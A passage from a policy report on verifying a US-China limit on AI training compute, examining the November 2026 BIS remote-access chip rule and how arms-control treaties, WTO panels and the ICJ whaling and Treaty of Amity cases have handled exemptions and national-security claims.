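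If Moonshot did rent chips in Thailand, visits to buyers in China would not have found them. Renting was also legal in many cases. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented chips that it was not allowed to buy.

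Officials may not act even when they suspect a company. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. The department listed it on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. A compute agreement that left each exporter to police its own sales would have the same weakness, since the exporter may have commercial reasons not to investigate them closely.

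### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

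BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. BIS counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one job between several sites. At the rate used above, a company that rented just under 750 chips would need about 39 days to reach the MIRI ceiling and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

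The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

Some duties continue after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre already using American chips needs permission before it starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must warn their customers of the permission requirement, and BIS expects them to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its tenants. If a data centre will not provide this information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. These ownership checks depend heavily on what tenants disclose,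 and they would not stop a Chinese developer that rented through a front company with convincing papers.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products or posts to show a user, because it judged them less of a threat. This civilian exemption depends on what the software does. A social-media company may run its recommender on the same type of chip that it uses to train a language model. To apply the exemption, the data centre has to know which job its tenant is running, and the tenant has a reason to say it is the recommender. The parties to a compute limit would face the same problem if the agreement exempted computing labelled "military".

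In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it was stopping companies from circumventing existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. Neither ministry cited a written promise that the rule broke.

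China was right that the November rule was new. The United States had told companies for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. But the November rule did not bring back the Affiliates Rule, which the United States had suspended at Busan. The Affiliates Rule covers sales to subsidiaries of listed firms, whereas the November rule covers rented computing and applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are listed.

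The timing does not suggest an attempt to wreck the truce either. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* attributes the rule to the outcry over Nvidia and Megaspeed, and suggests that the administration designed it to avoid antagonising China too much. If so, the United States would probably have issued the rule even without a truce, which was the test that best separated genuine from pretextual sanctions on Iran. China seems not to have treated the rule as a fatal breach, since it extended its suspension of the gallium ban eight days after the announcement.

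BIS's stated purpose may cause more trouble in a future agreement than its timing. The agency wants to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced AI models, whether or not the models are military. BIS accepts civilian Chinese buyers under the H200 conditions, but under the November rule it treats advanced training by a Chinese company as a threat in itself. It can reconcile the two by deciding licences case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it will, but a Chinese company cannot easily predict the result.

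### Chip access as the price of a limit

These disputes could affect what China gets for accepting a compute limit. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle a rival's AI industry.

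The threat works only if China believes that agreeing would spare it the controls. If it expects the controls either way, it loses little by refusing. China has some reason to doubt that it would be spared. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and in the same essay he urged governments to deny China advanced chips and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that China would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages in energy and cheap models were growing.

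An agreement that let the United States revive a chip ban on new security grounds would have the same defect, because China would still be bound by the ceiling but would have lost the chips it was promised in return. The parties would therefore have to settle at the start which controls survive. A ban on selling to the People's Liberation Army is the easiest to keep, because China maintains the same kind of ban on the American military. Deciding whether to keep the November rule is much harder. If both countries had agreed that runs below the ceiling were safe enough to allow, the United States could no longer justify the rule only on the grounds that it hinders Chinese training. It would need another reason, such as military use or a fear that China would stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

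Stockpiling is a serious concern, since chips sold under an agreement remain in China after it ends. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, it will have seven times China's total compute in 2027 and between three and five times as much by 2030. If it instead enforces its controls strictly and stops H200 sales, it will have 12 times as much in 2027 and between five and 17 times as much in 2030. The lower 2030 figures assume that China expands its own chip production. In that case, strict controls would leave the United States with five times China's compute instead of three, so the concession it could offer China would be worth much less by 2030 than it is now.

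Opponents of a bargain think the controls are too valuable to trade away. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", because frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. Those who favour both pacing and controls add that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that controls slow China without its consent. Controls also avoid the need for verification, since Chinese data centres that never received the chips don't have to be inspected.

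ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* partly supports this position. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could restrict its own developers without necessarily losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement with China. If that is right, the United States has less reason to offer chips in exchange for one. But a unilateral slowdown would not limit China's compute, and it depends on export controls that smugglers and cloud companies have already found ways around.

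Some proposals would have the United States sell chips to China and still keep its lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and capping their number, so that the American advantage stays fixed. Phillips-Robins would use each shipment as leverage. Either approach could make a promise of chip access easier to check, because the parties could count deliveries instead of having to agree on why a government had imposed a new control. But a fixed American advantage would keep China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

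## How have other treaties separated exempt from limited activity?

The disputes over Iran's laboratories and China's chips were largely about purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. Negotiators of several older arms agreements faced the same problem, because each agreement left some activity unrestricted that closely resembled what it limited. They mostly tried to base the limits on things outsiders could measure or photograph, rather than on purpose.

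| Agreement | Exempt activity | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (1972) | Fuelling a submarine reactor | Account for what enters and leaves the exemption |
| US-Soviet treaties on nuclear explosions (1974 and 1976) | Setting off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes | Make the label irrelevant by giving both purposes the same limit |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making nerve agents to test masks and antidotes | Cap the exemption and confine it to declared sites |
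| SALT II (1979) | Flying bomber-like aircraft on other missions | Require a difference that satellites can see |

Section T of the Iran deal used a different method, advance approval by the other parties.

### Submarine fuel: account for what enters and leaves

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from making them, and requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounts and inspections that track nuclear material. It doesn't bar them from using that material for non-explosive military purposes, such as powering a submarine. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the IAEA board's committee for negotiating the contents of safeguards agreements therefore wrote a clause on material for such uses. The clause became paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*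 (1972).

A state that wants to use paragraph 14 goes through four steps:

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep this material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
2. It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
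3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
4. It puts the material back under safeguards as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. Under the IAEA text, this agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore ask how much uranium a navy has taken, but it cannot ask to see the reactor or judge whether the navy needs the uranium.

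Suppose a state withdraws 500 kg of highly enriched uranium from safeguards for a submarine. Thirty years later the navy unloads the spent fuel and safeguards resume. The state says the reactor consumed 200 kg. If it consumed only 175 kg, the state could have kept the other 25 kg, which is roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. The reactor's operating records might expose the lie, but they would also show how heavily the submarine had been used, so the navy would want to keep them secret. If the state let inspectors measure the spent fuel, they could estimate the true figure, with some error.

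No state has ever concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted in November 2026, so nobody knows how well the paragraph would work. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the plan in 1989. Three countries are now negotiating arrangements.

Australia intends to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, under a pact called AUKUS. In June 2026 it was still in talks with the IAEA about the new facilities and the "material balance area", the zone for which inspectors add up everything that enters and leaves, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, 2026). Inspectors had already taken environmental samples at relevant locations in Australia. The three AUKUS governments say that the IAEA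 will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that Australia has diverted nothing. This promise goes beyond what paragraph 14 requires, and it will be hardest to keep while a submarine is at sea. The design may help, because Australia expects to receive its reactors as sealed units, which inspectors can count more easily than they can weigh loose fuel.

Brazil is building its own submarine and negotiates under a separate safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina. Article 13 of that agreement specifically mentions the propulsion of vehicles, including submarines, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start discussions (IAEA, 2024). By November 2025 the technical talks had accelerated and inspectors were regularly checking design information, according to Japan's statement to the IAEA Board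 of Governors (Shimizu, 2025). In May 2026 Brazil told the NPT's review conference that it was still consulting the IAEA on "Special Procedures" (Brazil, 2026). It wants the agency to be able to rule out diversion without learning sensitive technical or operational details.

South Korea formally asked for talks in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation on 8 October. It plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, well short of the 90% or more that weapons typically use. Brazil also plans to use low-enriched uranium. The British and American navies use weapons-grade fuel, so a gap in Australia's accounts would matter more.

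Governments also disagree about who should approve an arrangement. On 18 November China's ambassador, Li Song, argued that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) defends confidential talks between the agency and each state, but promises that the finished Australian arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it. InDepthNews, a news site, expects the Australian and Brazilian arrangements to set precedents for every other state without nuclear weapons that wants nuclear-powered submarines.

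Paragraph 14 also leaves unclear whether making naval reactor fuel counts as an exempt military activity. Safeguards stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", so if fuel production counts, a fuel factory could be exempt from inspection along with the submarine. South Korea seems to expect a narrower reading. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the IAEA would need to verify the facilities and material used for tests before the first launch.

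Suppliers may be better placed than the IAEA to insist on strict terms. The Australian mission says Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material to Australia only after it has an arrangement with the IAEA. The South Korean official expected Washington to withhold fuel too if talks with the IAEA went badly. But Brazil enriches its own uranium, so no foreign government can withhold its fuel. A state that already owned its AI chips would be in much the same position.

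### Peaceful nuclear explosions: make the label irrelevant

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The idea seemed less strange then, because the United States had already carried out 27 such tests to see whether nuclear charges could dig harbours or release natural gas. The Soviet Union eventually set off more than 100, some to put out fires at gas wells or create underground storage.

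India had not joined the NPT, and no treaty it had signed banned underground explosions. But its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. India said it had kept this promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test.

Inspecting the device could not have settled whether it was peaceful, because the same explosive could move earth or destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, provided the most damaging evidence against the "peaceful" label 23 years after the test, when he said that the device had been a bomb. India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998.

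The NPT bars members without nuclear weapons from making "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so they gain nothing by calling a device peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so they needed a different rule. On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's test, they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Article III exempted peaceful explosions and left them to a later agreement. Until the two countries made that agreement, either could in principle have tested a 500-kiloton warhead and claimed that the explosion was peaceful.

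The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited any single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests. Disguising a weapons test as engineering would therefore no longer allow a larger explosion. The two countries also agreed that testing a new explosive design did not count as a peaceful use and had to take place at a declared weapons test site.

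Engineers sometimes wanted to fire a row of charges together, so the treaty allowed group explosions of up to 1,500 kilotons in total. Each charge had to stay within 150 kilotons, and the other country had to be able to measure each one. If the Soviet Union had wanted to dig a canal with ten 100-kiloton charges, for example, it would have had to admit American observers to the site.

Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. In the 1980s the Reagan administration cited seismic waves from Soviet weapons tests to accuse the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists objected that the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of Soviet ones. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment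 concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site that year, and the two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990.

Better instruments could narrow this long dispute, but India and Canada could have measured the Pokhran explosion perfectly and still disagreed about whether it was peaceful.

The equal limit worked because it removed most of the benefit of an exemption. A Soviet engineer who needed a single 300-kiloton charge could not use one, and the treaty promised only to discuss larger explosions later. An equal limit on compute would hold armies to the same ceiling as companies, which many governments would refuse. It also wouldn't restrict what a state could learn from activity below the limit. Weapons designers could still have learned something from a peaceful explosion of 100 kilotons,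 although the rule on development tests reduced that risk.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. Its parties could reconsider the ban on peaceful explosions only by consensus. The treaty has not entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Chemical defence: cap the exemption and confine it

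The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, permits work "directly related to protection" against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, because an army needs some sarin to test whether its masks stop it. Under its general definition, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless the state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose.

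A state can lie about its intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also sets numerical limits for the agents on Schedule 1, its strictest list, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas.

| What the convention limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| A country's total Schedule 1 chemicals for protective, medical, pharmaceutical and research purposes | 1 tonne at any time |
| The amount it acquires for those purposes | 1 tonne a year |
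| Its main production site | One small-scale facility, with no reaction vessel above 100 litres and no more than 500 litres in all, ignoring vessels of 5 litres or less |
| Other production for protective work | One more facility, up to 10 kg a year |

A government must declare a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before it starts work. Each year the government reports what the facility made, used and stored, and what it expects the facility to make next. The treaty's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit to check the quantities and confirm that the total stays within a tonne. They don't have to decide whether each experiment was really for work on masks. The limits on equipment also help, because a site with small vessels and production lines that aren't allowed to run continuously would struggle to make agents in bulk.

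Confining exempt work to specific sites also makes it easier to show that an undeclared site violates the treaty. Medical and research laboratories may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring it, but the convention makes no such allowance for protective work. If inspectors found a military laboratory making nerve agent outside the two permitted facilities, the army could not justify it as protective work, such as testing masks.

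The IAEA's standard agreement caps its exemptions in a similar way. At a state's request, the agency exempts up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, adjusted for enrichment. That allowance covers either 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20% or 80 kg enriched to 5%. If the state wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again, which stops the state from using the exemption to hide activity in a larger stock.

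One tonne is small by military standards. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the convention, so a country that abused its entire allowance would have one forty-thousandth of that arsenal. The same fraction of the million chips in the earlier example would be 25 chips. But a tonne is still far more than murder or terrorism requires. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin.

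The ceiling also limits stocks better than it limits knowledge. Chemists who make a new agent to test a detector learn how to produce the agent, and making a few grams may be enough to learn this. Limits on quantity work well when harm grows with quantity. This is truer of a battlefield arsenal than of a recipe or a trained model that its owner can copy.

Another weakness is that the one-tonne ceiling covers only listed chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents, developed in the Soviet Union, were not on the list in March 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and suggested that other countries could have made the agent. In May the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a military institute in Brno had made and tested a small amount of a related agent the year before. Such work can be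 legitimate defence research, but the Schedule 1 ceiling and declarations did not apply to it because the agents were unlisted. States added the main Novichok families to the list, effective June 2020.

The declared part of the exemption has had regular checks, but a cap on declared facilities cannot reveal a secret one. The convention's strongest tool against undeclared work is the challenge inspection, which any party may demand at a suspicious site in another member state. No party demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the target would demand one in return.

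### SALT II: require a visible difference

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that would have limited each country to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later 2,250. It counted bombers by type so that neither side could argue about each aircraft's mission. But both air forces used bomber designs for other jobs, such as refuelling or hunting submarines, and wanted to keep those planes out of the total.

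The negotiators agreed to exempt such a plane if it had "functionally related observable differences" from the counted bombers. The differences had to be visible to the other side's own satellites and other surveillance, and had to show that the plane could not do a heavy bomber's job. A tanker built without bomb-bay doors could meet both requirements. Removing the bomb racks from inside a plane would not be enough, because satellites could not see the change. Painting "TANKER" on the roof would not be enough either, because it would not affect what the plane could do.

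This rule directly tested distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell one use of a technology from another. If a plane had no observable difference, its owner had to add one or accept that the plane would count toward the limit. The Soviet Union, for example, promised to add the necessary differences to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

The negotiators didn't apply the test to every aircraft. They exempted the Soviet Tu-142 by name in its anti-submarine configuration, although it was closely related to the Tu-95 bomber. They also relaxed the test for existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, even though these bombers counted towards a tighter ceiling. The bombers had to look different from others, but the difference did not have to affect what they could do. The United States added a curved fairing where the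 wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage. The missiles didn't depend on the fairing, so a country that wanted to cheat could have armed another plane without adding one.

The count excluded the Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, without any visible change to the plane. Americans disagreed about whether it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in flight. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range or increase its production rate. At their summit in Vienna, he separately confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Satellites could help check the production rate, but the promise about range depended partly on how the Soviet air force chose to use the plane.

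SALT II was tested only to a limited extent, because the US Senate never approved it. Carter asked senators to postpone their vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so the six-month deadline for the Soviet tankers never took effect. Both governments still said they would broadly observe the treaty's limits, and the United States did so until November 1986, when it openly exceeded one by deploying another B-52 with cruise missiles.

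Later treaties added inspections to satellite monitoring. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, let a country remove a bomber from the nuclear count by converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and let the other side inspect the result. Russia still complained in 2018 that it could not confirm the conversion of 41 American B-52s and 56 submarine missile launchers, because the changes might be reversible. The United States insisted that it had followed the treaty. An inspector who sees only a plane's present condition may find it hard to rule out a later reversal.

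## Who decides whether a national-security claim is genuine?

Under SALT II, each side could use its satellites to settle most arguments about which planes counted. When nothing visible shows whether an exemption applies, a few words in the treaty usually determine who judges the claim. Under a self-judging clause, the state claiming the exemption decides whether it applies. The strictest clauses require that state to convince outsiders before it acts.

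### From "which it considers necessary" to "necessary"

| Agreement | Wording | Who judges the claim |
|---|---|---|
| US-Peru trade agreement (2006) | Measures that a party "considers necessary", with a footnote telling tribunals to accept the claim | The claimant |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT (1947) | Action "which it considers necessary", in one of three listed situations | The claimant on necessity, a panel on the situation |
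| US-Iran Treaty of Amity (1955) | Measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests | A court |
| Whaling convention (1946) | Permits "for purposes of scientific research" | A court on purpose, the state on most conditions |
| Section T of the Iran deal (2015) | Use only with the other parties' approval | The other parties, in advance |

GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, is the most important of the intermediate cases. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints its security clause, Article XXI, and much of the first ruling on it. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but the action must concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The disputed chip controls would have to fit one of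 these categories.

If a compute agreement copied the words "which it considers" without listing the situations in which the exemption applies, each state could decide for itself that a training run was exempt. If the agreement left those words out, a court could review the whole claim.

Article XXI also lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A state can therefore claim the exemption and then refuse, on the same grounds, to explain why. The parallel agreement on services is slightly stricter, because its members must inform a council "to the fullest extent possible" when they take most kinds of security measures and when they end them.

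### The WTO's tests: an emergency, good faith and a plausible link

From January 2016, Russia required lorries carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter from Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine, at a set checkpoint, with seals and a registration card. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers GATT. Russia argued that no panel could examine the matter once a member invoked Article XXI, and did not try to show that its restrictions complied with trade rules.

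The United States, a third party to the case, also thought the panel could make no finding, because there was no legal standard for judging what a state considers essential to its security. China urged "extreme caution" but accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim.

The panel rejected Russia's argument in April 2019. It reasoned that the list of situations would not constrain the country claiming the exemption if that country could also decide whether it was in one of them. The drafting history supported this reading. In 1947 the American delegate had warned against a clause so broad that countries could take commercial measures "under the guise of security".

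The panel then applied three tests:

1. There had to be an emergency as a matter of objective fact, such as armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels were not enough.
2. The claimant had to define its security interests in good faith. It could not escape its obligations by "re-labelling" trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency was from war, the more precisely it had to explain itself.
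3. The link between the measure and the security interest had to be at least plausible.

If a measure passed all three, the claimant alone decided whether it was necessary.

Russia passed the panel's test, although it revealed very little. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical" involving unrest across a border, refugees and foreign sanctions, and said it could not disclose more. The panel relied on public facts, including a UN General Assembly resolution that recognised an armed conflict. The same resolution condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea. However, the panel did not ask who was responsible for the emergency, so a state could cite a conflict that it had started.

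The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) called the plausibility test a "relatively lax standard", but a government can still fail it. In 2020 another panel examined Saudi Arabia's treatment of beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, after the two countries broke off relations. The panel accepted that the rupture could explain why Saudi Arabia stopped beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between the rupture and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing beIN's broadcasts.

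The United States was also defending its own national-security claim. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* noted in 2019 that the United States and Saudi Arabia had both argued in pending cases that WTO members could judge their own security claims. Donald Trump had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, saying that imports threatened national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each complained to the WTO.

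In December 2022 panels found against the United States in all four cases. The United States had cited a worldwide glut of steel, but the panels did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations. The Biden administration replied that it would keep the tariffs and that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The appeals left the rulings without legal force.

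The steel cases show that panels can use an objective test to expose an economic measure presented as a security measure, without investigating anyone's motives. The emergency test would work less well for exempt computing. Armies train models in peacetime, so few governments would accept an exemption that applied only during a crisis. The plausibility test would exclude very little, because armies already use the same general-purpose models as companies.

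### The whaling case: does the stated purpose explain the scale?

The fullest judicial test of a pretextual label is a whaling case. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but the whaling convention exempts whaling that a government permits "for purposes of scientific research". Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986. The next season it began a research programme that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it launched a larger programme, JARPA II. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court.

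In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whether a state's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan at first wanted the judges to check only whether its decision to allow the whaling was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

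The International Court of Justice asked whether JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme, involved scientific research, and found that it broadly did. The court then asked whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, and on this question the figures weighed against Japan.

| Subject | Japan's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | About 850 a year | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
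| Fin whales | 50 a year after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 a year after a two-year trial | None |
| Published science | Findings on four research aims | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to those aims |

By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. The first of the two papers used data from only seven of them, and the second used data from only two.

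The planned catch of minke whales was roughly double that of the earlier programme, although the two programmes had much the same aims. Japan said it needed the increase partly to model how whale species compete with one another. But that research also required fin and humpback whales, and Japan caught almost none. Its main research ship could not haul these larger whales aboard. By Japan's own calculations, its planned samples of fin and humpback whales were also too small.

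The judges examined how Japan had arrived at 850. Japan calculated the minke sample over six years and the other samples over 12, and a shorter period generally requires a larger annual catch. Japan did not explain this choice consistently, and its own expert witness called the six-year period "arbitrary". The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales with other methods.

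Japan blamed the low catches on a ship fire and sabotage by activists, but the catch was already down to 505 and then 551 before the sabotage it cited. Japan also said that smaller catches could still produce useful results, which made it harder to justify a target of 850.

In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency told a parliamentary committee that the whaling programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, officials may have other motives as long as the research aims alone justify the programme as designed and carried out, so the judges did not treat the statement as proof of a hidden commercial purpose. Japan could sell the meat to fund its research, but it could not kill more whales than the research reasonably required just to raise money.

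The judges ruled by 12 votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research and that Japan must revoke them. They did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling. Australia won without proving Japan's actual motive, because Japan's stated purpose did not explain the size of its programme.

The same reasoning could help with dual-use training runs, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The other parties could ask whether the military purpose alone would justify a run of that size, instead of asking which purpose came first. If an army needed a model to sort satellite images, for example, its government would have to explain why a run below the limit could not produce one.

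However, the judges had the kind of evidence that a defence ministry would try hard to keep secret. Japan had submitted a research plan with numerical targets, and nobody disputed how many whales it had killed. A military programme might also have good reasons to miss its targets, such as a change in the threat it faced.

A state can also adapt after losing a case. In 2015 Japan began a new Antarctic programme with a planned catch of 333 minke whales a year. It also excluded disputes about living marine resources from its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

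### The Treaty of Amity: a court judges what is "necessary"

The 1955 Treaty of Amity between Iran and the United States protected trade and investment but allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The International Court of Justice considered similar wording in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. It contrasted the plain word "necessary" with GATT's "which it considers necessary" and concluded that a state invoking the exception could not decide alone whether its measures qualified.

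In 2003 the ICJ applied this reading to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States said that Iran had used the platforms to support attacks on shipping. The judges noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but not about military activity on the platforms. This suggested that the United States had not considered its attacks necessary at the time. The judges rejected the security defence, but Iran still lost because they found that the attacks had not interfered with trade protected by the treaty.

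A state's earlier complaints could help show whether its national-security claim is genuine. If a government revived a chip ban, citing cyberattacks, its partners could check whether it had raised those attacks with them before. But a government might have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources, so silence would not prove that the claim was a pretext.

The 1955 Treaty of Amity became important again after Trump left the nuclear deal. Iran sued on 16 July 2018, and the United States began re-imposing sanctions on 6 August (Steptoe, *US Withdraws from Treaty of Amity with Iran*). On 3 October the International Court of Justice ordered temporary measures while the case continued and asked both countries not to aggravate the dispute (*Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*, 2018). The order was unanimous but limited (Chachko, *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*,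 2019).

The order required the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and parts for the safety of civil aircraft. The judges thought that the security clause could not plausibly cover humanitarian goods but might cover some of the other sanctions, so they left the oil and banking sanctions in place. They could rule quickly because they were deciding only what was plausible and left the question of what was necessary for later.

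The United States responded by withdrawing from the treaty. In February 2021 the judges ruled that they could hear Iran's case, because the treaty had been in force when Iran sued.

In March 2023 the ICJ decided a separate case that Iran had brought in 2016 over its frozen assets. The United States argued that Iran had "unclean hands" because it sponsored terrorism, but the judges dismissed this defence, according to TRT World's *ICC rules US illegally froze Iranian assets, orders to pay compensation* (the headline should say ICJ). They also found that the United States had not convincingly shown that its security required a 2012 order freezing the assets of Iran's government and banks, even allowing it some discretion. Iran won compensation for some companies, but the judges said they had no jurisdiction over $1.75 billion belonging to its central bank.

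With the treaty gone, Iran has tried another forum. *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports that Iran has filed a claim at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal over military attacks and sanctions. The claim relies on a 1981 American promise not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs.

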